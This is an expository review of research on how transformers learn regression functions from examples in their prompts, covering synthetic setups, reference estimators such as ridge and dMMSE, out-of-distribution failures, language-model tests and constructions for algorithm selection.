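# How transformers learn simple functions from examples in the prompt: synthetic regression studies

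## How the experiments are set up and what the models are compared with

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with translation in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* A language model receives the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". The two complete word pairs are enough for the model to identify the task, even though the prompt doesn't mention French or English.

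The ability to learn from examples in the prompt became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Since 2022, researchers have studied it by training small transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) from scratch on artificial regression problems, in which the model predicts one number from a list of others. They compare the model's predictions with those of standard statistical methods. Garg and colleagues found that such a model predicts unseen linear functions about as well as the best method available. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved that one transformer can choose among several methods to suit the prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks and found that training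 on a large but finite number lets a model solve new ones.

### Why numbers replace words

The translation example is hard to interpret because a language model has already read a great deal of French and English. If it answers "dog", it may have inferred the task from the two pairs, or it may only have recognised a task it had met many times before. Garg and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for not using text. Nobody can list all the tasks in a web-sized collection of text or work out the best possible guess after two word pairs.

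In synthetic regression studies, the experimenters write the program that generates the data, so they know every training task and can change the number of tasks. They can also calculate the best possible predictor and measure how far the model falls short of it. The drawback is that the tasks are unlike language. A model that fits linear functions of random numbers may have little in common with one that translates text, and Garg and colleagues leave open how much of this behaviour large language models share.

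### From a weight vector to a trained model

Each task is a weight vector w, a list of d numbers. It defines the function f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each entry of the input x by the matching weight and adds up the products.

1. Draw w at random, each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw the inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same distribution, independently of w.
3. Compute the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. Garg and colleagues stop there in their main experiment; Raventós and colleagues add normal noise with variance 0.25 to each label.
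4. Arrange the numbers as the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, followed by a query input whose label the model has to predict.

Garg and colleagues mostly use d = 20 and about 40 pairs, Raventós and colleagues d = 8 and up to 16.

A transformer passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, each position computes a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A small network then transforms each position separately. In the GPT-2 style models used in these experiments, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the prediction for an input depends on that input and the pairs before it, but not on the input's own label.

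Some plumbing is necessary because x has d entries and y only one. Garg and colleagues pad each label with zeros to length d, and a learned linear map converts inputs and labels to the width the network uses. They read the prediction of yᵢ off the position of xᵢ and ignore the outputs at label positions. One pass through the sequence therefore yields a prediction from no examples, one from a single example, and so on up to k. Training minimizes the average squared error over all of them:

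$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(T_\theta(x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_i,y_i,x_{i+1})-y_{i+1}\Big)^2\right]$$

T is the transformer, θ is its weights, and the average is over random prompts. The vector w never appears in the input. Garg and colleagues train for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, each with its own w, for a total of 32 million tasks. A model that used the same w for every prompt would do badly on nearly all of them, so to lower its error the model has to extract information about w from the pairs. After pretraining, the researchers freeze θ and test the model on prompts built from new weight vectors.

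Raventós and colleagues change only how the weight vector w is chosen. Before training, they draw a fixed list of M weight vectors, and every training prompt takes its w from that list. They still draw new inputs and noise for each prompt.

The layout of the sequence also varies between papers. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which each x shares one position with its y, the query has a zero in place of its label, and the model predicts only that last label. With this layout, the network doesn't have to bring each input together with its label. The proofs of Bai and colleagues use the same layout with a few marker entries added.

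### What counts as learning a function class

A function class is the family from which tasks come, such as all linear functions in 20 dimensions. Garg and colleagues define success on a whole class. Take a distribution over the functions f in the class and a distribution over inputs, and let P be a prompt made from a random f and random inputs. A model T learns the class in context up to error ε if

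$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell\big(T(P),\, f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big]\le \varepsilon$$

where ℓ is a measure of error, here the squared difference. Because the left-hand side is an average, a model can meet the definition and still fail badly on rare functions. The claim also holds only for the two distributions named: change how the inputs arise and it has to be tested again.

By definition, an in-context learner need not be a neural network. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares can be viewed as an in-context learner for linear models, since it also takes pairs and a query and returns a number. The transformer's procedure came from training on prompts rather than being written by a person, so it makes sense to compare it directly with textbook methods.

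To put errors on a common scale, papers often use the normalized error, which is the squared error divided by d. With w and x drawn as above, w·x has variance d, so always predicting zero gives a normalized error of 1.

### The reference methods

Least squares picks the weight vector with the smallest total squared error on the k examples in the prompt. When k is smaller than the input dimension d, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest. If the labels carry no noise, least squares recovers the true weight vector w exactly once k reaches d. Before that, it recovers only the part of w that lies in directions the inputs cover, and its normalized error averages 1 − k/d, or 0.5 after ten examples in 20 dimensions. No method can achieve a lower average error on these tasks, because the prompt holds no information about the rest of w.

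Noise changes the picture, since least squares fits the noise along with the signal. Ridge regression counters this with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The term XᵀX measures how much information the examples provide about each direction. Adding σ²I shrinks the estimate towards zero, strongly in directions with little information and only slightly in directions with a lot. When σ² is zero and X has full column rank, the estimate equals the least squares estimate.

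Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. It suits tasks in which only a few inputs matter, such as the class of functions from Garg and colleagues in which only three of the 20 weights are non-zero. Lasso has no closed-form solution, so a computer has to approach the answer step by step. It is a strong method for such tasks, but a model can still achieve a lower error.

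The floor is the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest average error for a stated distribution of tasks and noise. For squared error, it predicts the average of the possible labels, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. In a linear problem, this is the same as averaging the possible weight vectors w in that way and multiplying the result by the query. This average depends on the prior, which is the distribution of weight vectors assumed before seeing the prompt. If w comes from the standard normal distribution and the noise is also normal, the ridge formula above gives the average.

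If instead the only possible tasks are the M weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾ of pretraining, the average is a finite sum, which Raventós and colleagues call the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}$$

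The memorizing estimator checks how well each pretraining task explains the examples, turns these fits into probabilities that add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the tasks. The name is fair because the estimator needs the complete list of pretraining tasks. With no examples, it returns the unweighted average of the list, while ridge regression returns zero.

When M is finite, dMMSE is the exact minimizer of the training objective, but ridge predicts better on new tasks drawn from the normal distribution. A transformer that minimized the training objective exactly would therefore do worse on new tasks than one that predicted as ridge does.

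Papers scale the ridge penalty differently. Raventós and colleagues set it to σ², and Bai and colleagues set it to dσ²/k. Both are Bayes-optimal in their own setting. When the loss is a plain sum of squared errors, the optimal penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of each weight. Raventós and colleagues use this loss and give each weight variance 1, so the penalty is σ². Bai and colleagues give each weight variance 1/d, which would make the penalty dσ², but they average the loss over the k examples instead of summing it, which divides the penalty by k.

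### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose d = 1, so w is a single number, and pretraining contained just two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. The noise variance is 0.25. The model is then given a new task, w = 0.5, with one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5 (the noise happened to be zero).

Least squares divides y by x and estimates 0.5. Ridge gives 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. For dMMSE, the task w = 1 misses the label by 0.5 and scores exp(−0.25/0.5) = exp(−0.5). The task w = −1 misses by 1.5 and scores exp(−2.25/0.5) = exp(−4.5). The first score is about 55 times the second, so their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, and the estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96.

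| Examples in the prompt | Least squares | Ridge | dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task w = 0.5, one example (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| New task w = 0.5, ten such examples | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Seen task w = 1, one example (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.999 |

More data makes dMMSE worse on the new task. After ten examples, it assigns essentially all probability to w = 1, the nearer of the only two values it allows, while the ridge estimate approaches the correct value of 0.5. On the seen task, dMMSE does better than ridge. After a single example, its estimate is almost exactly right, while the ridge estimate is still 0.8.

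Least squares looks unbeatable in the table only because the labels contain no noise. If x stays at 1 but w and the noise vary according to their distributions, the squared error after one example averages 0.25 for least squares and 0.20 for ridge.

### What a match can and cannot show

If a transformer trained on those two tasks answers 0.4 on the first prompt, it is behaving like ridge regression rather than dMMSE. Researchers make such comparisons over thousands of random prompts. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) measure the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs on the same prompts, and Raventós and colleagues use a version of this measure. This is stricter than comparing error rates, because two predictors can be equally accurate on average and still disagree on individual prompts.

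Even if a model's predictions match a reference method's exactly, the model may compute them differently. In the example above, dMMSE equals tanh(Σxy/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. A network that summed the products of x and y and applied that function to the scaled total would match dMMSE on every prompt without ever comparing the two tasks. Ridge regression can also be computed in several ways: by inverting a matrix, by updating the solution one example at a time, or by running gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error) until it settles. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer's layers can carry out a single gradient step or a single ridge update, and that stacking layers gives more steps. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and they note that trained models might implement something else.

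A model may also match a method on the prompts tested but differ from it on others. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a model on 20-dimensional inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace. It did well on new tasks with inputs from that subspace and badly on inputs at right angles to it, a change that doesn't affect least squares. Even on familiar inputs, its error was orders of magnitude above that of least squares once examples outnumbered dimensions. Least squares is exact up to rounding on noise-free data, so any leftover error looks huge beside it, but the gap does show that the model was not computing exact least squares. Anwar and colleagues found that larger transformers trained by the same recipe from different random starting points perform alike on ordinary prompts but often respond differently to prompts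 altered to force a wrong answer, which suggests they may not share one algorithm.

Researchers still dispute how trained models arrive at their predictions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) calls the theory unsettled even for function classes on which in-context learning reportedly works, and treats the results of Hill and colleagues as consistent with memorization. That goes too far if it means the model memorized tasks, because it also predicted well on new tasks, whose weight vectors were held out from training. However, its procedure did not carry over to inputs outside the subspace familiar from training.

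## Experiments on which functions a trained transformer can learn from examples

The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained predicts linear functions almost as accurately as least squares. The model has 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and was pretrained on 32 million random functions of 20 variables. Its normalized error on new functions is 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares is exact from the 20th example on. Simpler methods, such as averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs, do far worse.

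Garg and colleagues also measured how the prediction changes when the query changes slightly, which shows the weight vector the model is in effect using. With fewer than 20 examples, this vector points in almost exactly the same direction as the part of w that the examples determine, as the least squares solution does.

### Could stored tasks explain the result?

The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, and Garg and colleagues checked how closely any of them was likely to match a new one. They drew 32 million random vectors and used the closest one to each new test vector to make predictions. The average error was 0.216, about 360 times the model's error after 40 examples. Random vectors in 20 dimensions tend to be far apart, so even the closest of the 32 million is typically about 2.1 away from a target vector whose length is about 4.5.

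They then trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, with new inputs for every prompt. The closest stored vector would now give an error of 0.505, yet this model did nearly as well on new functions as the unrestricted one. Even 1,000 vectors were enough for some learning from examples. (Raventós and colleagues later studied this dependence on the number of training tasks much more closely.)

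The calculation assumes that the model picks a single stored vector. It could also combine several, and some linear combination of 20 independent vectors equals any w exactly. But finding that combination from the examples is the regression problem itself, so memorization still wouldn't explain the model's performance.

### Sparse functions, trees and small networks

Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of three harder function classes, again with 20 inputs.

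| Function class | Examples | Transformer error | Error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 non-zero weights | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62 |
| Linear, 3 non-zero weights | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy learning 0.80, XGBoost 0.62 |
| The same trees, other methods given only the signs of the inputs | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy learning 0.50, XGBoost 0.31 |
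| Two-layer networks | 100 | 0.17 | Network trained on the prompt 0.17 |

On the sparse functions, the transformer clearly exploits the sparsity, since plain least squares would still have an error of 0.5 after ten examples. Lasso does slightly better than the transformer at that point, partly because Garg and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and kept the one that did best with ten examples.

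Each decision tree makes four yes-or-no checks in a row, each on whether one input is positive, and then returns the number stored at the end of that path. Greedy learning builds such a tree one split at a time, and XGBoost adds up many small trees. The transformer beats both by a wide margin, but it had trained on millions of trees from the same distribution as the test trees, all with depth 4 and splits at zero. The other methods had 100 examples and some tuning of their settings, so they also had to work out the thresholds.

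Giving XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on, cuts its error from 0.62 to 0.31. This closes about three fifths of the gap with the transformer. Some of the rest probably comes from other regularities that the transformer could pick up in training, such as the distribution of the stored numbers. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a distribution of trees and use it in a single pass. It doesn't show that the transformer is a better tree learner in general, and the ranking could easily reverse on trees with other thresholds. A fairer comparison would be with the Bayes-optimal predictor for these trees, which Garg and colleagues did not have.

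The tie on two-layer networks is less impressive than it looks. These networks have 100 hidden units, each computing max(0, z) for a random weighted sum z of the inputs. If z is normal with variance 1, the average square of max(0, z) is 0.5. The linear part, z/2, contributes 0.25 to this total, and the constant part contributes 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Adding up many units with random signs preserves these proportions, so about 82% of the network's average squared output comes from a constant plus a linear function, and 18% comes from curvature. An error of 0.17 is roughly what a method would get if it found the constant and linear parts exactly but missed the curvature.

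This may also be why the transformer trained on networks can learn linear functions. Its error on them is 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. This is close to the error of a network fitted to the prompt (0.37 and 0.003) but much higher than that of least squares, which is exact.

### Why training on easier problems first mattered

Garg and colleagues began training on smaller problems, with only five non-zero entries in each input and 11 pairs in each prompt. Every 2,000 steps, they let one more entry be non-zero and added two pairs, until the prompts reached full size. For linear functions with d = 50, training runs with this schedule came close to the best possible error, while none of the runs without it made real progress in 500,000 steps.

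Without the schedule, the error stays flat for a long stretch and then drops sharply. The flat stretch tends to be longer in higher dimensions and almost disappears at ten. A model that starts with five dimensions largely avoids it and afterwards only has to extend a method that already works to more dimensions. Garg and colleagues leave open why the flat stretch exists. At d = 20, training succeeds with or without the schedule and reaches about the same accuracy.

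### Prompts unlike those in training

The transformer trained on linear functions reached errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 on test prompts drawn in the same way as its training prompts. Garg and colleagues also tested the model on changed prompts without retraining it.

The most telling change was adding noise to the labels. With noisy labels, the error of least squares falls as examples are added, rises to a peak as their number nears the number of dimensions, and then falls again. The transformer's error follows the same pattern, which is called double descent. At the peak, least squares has just enough freedom to fit every noisy label, which can require very large weights. Ridge regression with the right penalty would avoid the peak, but the transformer was trained without noise, so training did not favor shrinking its estimates. The shared peak is better evidence that the transformer uses a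 procedure similar to least squares than its accuracy is, because many good methods would be just as accurate.

Other changes increase the error more. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the model matches least squares for the first ten examples and then stops improving. In another test, all the example inputs share one pattern of plus and minus signs (they lie in one orthant), and the query usually has a different pattern. The model's errors are then 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40, about three and seven times the usual ones, though still far below those of nearest-neighbour averaging. Garg and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch.

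Changes of scale produce the clearest failure. These are the errors after 40 examples, where least squares would be exact throughout:

| Scaling factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights scaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.028 |
| Inputs scaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Tripling the weights and tripling the inputs have the same effect on the labels, because each label is the product of the two. The size of the labels therefore can't explain why the error is about 20 times larger with tripled inputs than with tripled weights. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would show a similar asymmetry. Its steps grow with the square of the inputs, so a step size that suits the training inputs overshoots on larger ones. Larger weights don't cause this problem. Larger transformers did better under most of the changes, but not consistently when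 the inputs were rescaled.

### Boundary values

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested larger scales on a simpler problem, f(x) = ax + b with a single input. They trained one model on values of a, b and x between −5 and 5, so the largest possible training label was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When the prompt contains examples of f(x) = 9x, the model's predictions follow the line up to about 30 and then flatten, and they do the same at −30. Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values and found them in every transformer they tested. When the labels in the prompt lie far outside the limits, the predictions become erratic.

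Training on a wider range moves the limits outwards but reduces precision. A follow-up paper, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025), reports both effects. With test coefficients between −1 and 1, a model trained on that range has a squared error of 0.000009, against 0.13 for one trained on −10 to 10. With test coefficients between −10 and 10, the model trained on the narrower range has an error of 27, against 0.49 for the other. Part of this trade-off may come from the training objective. Squared error counts a miss of 0.3 the same whether the label is 1 or 100, so training on large labels does little to make the model accurate on small ones.

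The follow-up also explains why limits exist. Just before the prediction, a GPT-2 style network rescales its last internal vector so that its length can't exceed a fixed bound. The prediction is a fixed weighted sum of that vector's entries, so it can't exceed some maximum, whatever the prompt contains. But the rescaling isn't the only cause, because when Naim and colleagues trained a model without the final rescaling, its error on coefficients between −10 and 10 was 36, no better than before.

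They also suspect the attention layers. When the query lies far outside the training range, attention in the first layer concentrates on the equivalent of about two positions in the prompt, so the model uses few of the examples. Spreading the attention out again did not fix the predictions, either in an already trained model or with retraining, so it is unclear whether the concentration causes the failure or only accompanies it.

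### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

The measurements mostly agree. In the 2024 experiments, tripling the spread of the coefficients gives an error of 0.3, compared with 19.2 for always predicting zero. This is 0.016 on the normalized scale, which is small, as is the 0.028 that Garg and colleagues found for tripled weights. With uniformly distributed coefficients, the follow-up gets a higher figure, 0.15. Garg and colleagues stopped at a factor of 3, but Naim and colleagues went on to 10, where the normalized error reaches 0.37 and averaging the three nearest labels would give 0.02.

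Both groups also find that rescaling the inputs increases error more than rescaling the labels does. In the follow-up, a transformer trained on random networks with ten inputs has a normalized error of 0.23 before any rescaling. Tripling the range of the inputs raises it to 0.77, about as much as multiplying the labels by ten does.

Garg and colleagues conclude that their model has learned linear regression with some generality, while Naim and colleagues conclude that theirs did not use linear regression at all. Both sets of models meet Garg and colleagues' definition of success, which is a low average error on stated distributions. Naim and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a model that has learned linear functions should work for any inputs and any coefficients, as least squares does.

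The best evidence for the stricter verdict ("did not use linear regression") is a test in which Naim and colleagues multiplied every label in a prompt by the same factor. Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and gradient descent starting from zero all multiply their predictions by that factor too. The transformer's prediction grows by less, even without the final rescaling, so the model isn't carrying out any of these methods exactly outside the training range. Within that range, the double descent that Garg and colleagues saw suggests that it may still approximate one of them very well, and the verdict is too strong if it rules that out.

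### Language models trained on text

Large language models are trained on text rather than on prompts full of regression problems, so these results may not carry over to them. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe a test of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on linear regression prompts, but they report results only for classification by other models. Their work therefore provides no evidence on regression.

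In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models 50 examples written as text and asked for the next output. On linear functions in which one of three inputs mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 2.26 for GPT-4. Random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, had an error of 5.32, but it is poorly suited to linear functions, so linear regression is the more useful comparison. The language models also did well on several curved functions with known formulas, but did poorly on functions from random neural networks.

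A language model may have seen a standard formula or dataset during training, and Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, doubt that Vacareanu and colleagues ruled this out. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 real data on used cars, insurance costs and university admissions. Predictions were best with the real column names, worse with labels such as "Feature 1", and worst when random numbers replaced the outputs. The models therefore used both the numbers in the prompt and prior knowledge about subjects such as cars or insurance.

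Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, avoid familiar formulas by drawing random curves from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Gaussian process regression with the correct settings is Bayes-optimal for these curves. As examples accumulate, the errors of Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights generally approach those of this method. They also stay well below the expected error of copying the nearest example's label, but that error is easy to beat. By the variances that Akata and colleagues state, the noise is as large as the signal, so always answering zero would do as well as nearest-neighbour copying at its best. On some of the rougher functions, the language models have lower errors than Gaussian process regression. No method can beat a truly optimal predictor on average, so either the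 regression was not quite optimal or the difference is due to chance.

The broadest test so far uses much stronger models. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 examples from 20 scientific datasets, six of them published after the models' training cutoffs. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. With five examples and the real variable names, the language models had a median R² of 0.35, compared with −0.08 for the three best conventional machine learning methods. With 100 examples, the two groups performed about equally well.

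Most of the language models' early lead came from the column names, which added 0.34 to the median R² at five examples but only 0.04 at 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed nearly all of the benefit, so the models were using knowledge about particular quantities and not just the general topic. Without names, the language models matched the conventional methods at five and ten examples but fell behind TabPFN from 25 onwards. TabPFN is also a transformer that learns from examples in its prompt, and like the models of Garg and colleagues, it was pretrained on synthetic tasks.

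## Proofs and tests that one transformer can choose among statistical methods

Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each function class, so none of their models had to identify the class from the examples. Bai and colleagues studied models that must identify the type of problem, first with proofs and then by training transformers on mixtures of problems.

### Gradient descent with attention layers

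The proof starts with a transformer that carries out one method, ridge regression. Each position in the sequence, or token, holds an input xⱼ, its label yⱼ, a marker that separates the examples from the query, and a running estimate ŵ of the weight vector, which starts at zero. One attention layer updates the estimate:

$$\hat w \;\leftarrow\; \hat w-\eta\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat w\cdot x_j-y_j)\,x_j+\lambda\hat w\Big]$$

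This is a step of gradient descent, with step size η and ridge penalty λ. An attention layer can compute it because attention consists of scores and weighted sums:

1. For each example, a part of the layer called a head combines ŵ from the current token with xⱼ and yⱼ from the example's token. The resulting score, ŵ·xⱼ − yⱼ, is the amount by which the current estimate overshoots the label.
2. The head replaces negative scores with zero, an operation called ReLU. A second head therefore computes the same score with the opposite sign, so that undershooting counts too.
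3. The heads multiply each score by the input xⱼ and the step size, average over the examples, and add the result to ŵ with the appropriate sign. A third head subtracts the penalty term.

The query's label slot holds only a placeholder zero, so the marker keeps the query out of the sum. After the last gradient step, one more layer multiplies ŵ by the query input and writes the prediction into that slot.

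In the one-dimensional example from the first section (x = 1, y = 0.5, penalty 0.25), a step size of 0.4 gives estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 after one, two and three layers. Each layer halves the distance to the ridge answer of 0.4. The earlier construction by Akyürek and colleagues needs several layers, rather than one, to perform a gradient step on a single example.

### How deep the transformer has to be

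In higher dimensions, the estimate converges slowly in directions where the inputs vary little, and those directions determine the depth. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most three heads per layer can come within ε of the ridge prediction if its number of layers is

$$L=\Big\lceil 2\kappa\,\log\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rceil+1,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta+\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda}$$

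Here α and β are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of XᵀX/k, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. Each input has length at most B_x, and the ridge solution has length at most B_w/2.

With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie roughly between 0 and 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best penalty is 0.25, so κ = 4.25/0.25 = 17. For an accuracy of one thousandth of the largest possible prediction (B_xB_w/2ε = 1,000), the formula gives 236 layers, compared with 12 in the models that Bai and colleagues trained.

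The comparison only illustrates how loose the bound is, because the bound gives a depth that is always sufficient and a real model may need far fewer layers. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent would still have 27% of its initial error in the slowest direction after 11 steps. But each layer of a transformer has its own weights and so can have its own step size, and the best schedule of step sizes would leave less than 1%. At a noise level of 0.1, however, κ is about 400, the formula gives more than 5,500 layers, and even the best schedule could leave 60% of the initial error after 11 steps. A 12-layer model that predicts well at that noise level probably uses a faster method than plain gradient descent.

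Lasso and logistic regression need small changes to the same design. For Lasso, the small network after each attention layer moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, without letting it cross zero. The number of layers proved to be enough grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is now how far Lasso's objective is above its minimum. Logistic regression predicts the probability that a label is 1 by passing w·x through an S-shaped curve. The attention heads can only approximate that curve with straight pieces, and the number of heads grows roughly as 1/ε².

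### Two ways to choose a method

Bai and colleagues then give two constructions for algorithm selection.

The first mechanism works like a validation set. Markers divide the examples in the prompt into a fitting part and a held-out part. The transformer runs J methods in parallel on the fitting part, such as ridge regression with J different penalties. Three further layers measure each method's error on the held-out examples and average the predictions of all methods whose error is within a small margin of the lowest.

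The second construction runs a test on the prompt before fitting any model. To tell classification from regression, one attention layer gives each label a score of 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1 and a score of 0 if it is clearly neither, then averages the scores. Six heads are enough because the score needs a triangular bump at 0 and another at 1, and each bump takes three ReLU pieces. The transformer's output approximates logistic regression when all labels are 0 or 1 and, with high probability, least squares when the labels vary continuously.

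Bai and colleagues apply the validation method to linear tasks with J possible noise levels, where the prompt doesn't reveal which level applies. They prove that a transformer can come close to the Bayes-optimal error, with an excess of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log J}{k}\Big)^{1/3}$$

This rate comes from a trade-off. Holding out a fraction f of the examples adds an error of about f, because fewer remain for fitting. Comparing J methods on only fk examples adds a random error of about √(log J / (fk)). The two errors are equal when f is the cube root above.

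The guarantee is for large k and d, and it is very weak at the size of the experiments. With two noise levels and 20 examples, the bound is 0.33, measured in half the squared error, if the unstated constant is 1. Always predicting zero is only about 0.37 worse than the best predictor in the same units when the noise levels are 0.1 and 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 5,500 examples.

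A further theorem covers the excess error from pretraining on a finite number of prompts. This error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many, and deeper or wider transformers need more. For the two noise levels above, with constants and logarithms dropped, this error term is still 0.9 at the 38 million prompts that Bai and colleagues used. The theorem also assumes that training finds the allowed weights with the lowest training error, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

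### Training on mixtures of problems

Bai and colleagues trained a GPT-2 style model on linear tasks in 20 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in half of the prompts and 0.5 in the other half. After 20 examples, the optimal ridge penalty is 0.01 for the lower noise level and 0.25 for the higher. Standard formulas for ridge regression in high dimensions show how much using the wrong penalty affects the error. The table gives the squared error in predicting the noise-free label, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

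| Noise level | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The small penalty does worse than predicting zero when the noise is high, so a model that treated all prompts alike would be easy to detect.

The model trained on the mixture comes close to the best possible error at both noise levels and does better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Models trained on one noise level are near-optimal at that level and worse at the other. The same pattern holds when the mixture combines noise-free regression with classification. One model nearly matches least squares on the regression tasks and logistic regression on the classification tasks. Telling these tasks apart is easier than telling noise levels apart, because a single label such as 0.37 shows that the task is regression, while the noise level has to be judged from how closely a linear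 function fits the examples.

Bai and colleagues also trained models with the ReLU attention used in their proofs. On single problems, these models matched the best standard method in four cases out of five. The exception was sparse regression, where ordinary training did not produce a model better than least squares. They had to add a second training objective that pushed the model's internal vectors towards the true w, and train for two million steps instead of 300,000. Even then, the model matched Lasso only at some penalty strengths. They had proved that suitable weights for Lasso exist if the transformer is deep enough, so either the model's 12 layers were too few or training failed to find those weights. Garg and colleagues' GPT-2 style model nearly matched Lasso without such help.

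### Validation or a Bayesian average?

The experiments show that trained models select in the behavioural sense: one model acts like different methods on different prompts. They don't show that it uses either of the constructions. Bai and colleagues themselves point out that the Bayes-optimal predictor for mixed noise has another form. It averages the J ridge predictions:

$$\hat y=\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_j\,\hat y_j,\qquad p_j\;\propto\;\pi_j\;\mathcal N\!\Big(y;\;0,\;\tfrac1d XX^\top+\sigma_j^2 I\Big)$$

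Here ŷⱼ is the ridge prediction with the best penalty for noise level σⱼ, and πⱼ is the share of pretraining prompts with that level. The last factor is the probability density of the prompt's labels if σⱼ is the true level. No examples are held out. One noise level gains nearly all the weight as examples accumulate.

The trained model's accuracy at 20 examples is evidence against the validation construction, at least in its literal form. Under the trade-off above, the construction would hold out about a third of the prompt, leaving 13 examples to fit 20 unknown weights. Even without noise, no method can get an error below 1 − 13/20 = 0.35 from 13 examples. At the low noise level the best possible error is about 0.1, and the trained model comes close to it, so it can't be discarding a third of the examples. Its prompts also lacked the markers that the construction uses to split them. A Bayesian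 average, or an approximation of one, fits these results better.

Later work on other mixtures supports the same conclusion. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian average for several families of regression tasks, including linear functions and functions of tanh-transformed inputs. The transformer's predictions closely match the average, and after a few examples they approach those of a predictor given the correct family.

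*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) uses the Bayesian account to explain why a model trained on simple and complex families prefers the simple one when both fit. A complex family spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it assigns less to the one observed. The paper derives this for random sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last few. The derivation assumes that the transformer is Bayes-optimal, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

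A trained model may also make nearly the same choice with a simpler calculation. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on one earlier symbol, and the model must infer how far back that symbol is. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that scores each candidate distance by averaging its normalized transition probabilities, whereas computing the exact Bayesian weights would require multiplying probabilities. Trained transformers appear to behave much like this construction. The task isn't regression, but the result suggests that near-Bayesian accuracy doesn't establish that a model performs Bayesian calculations.

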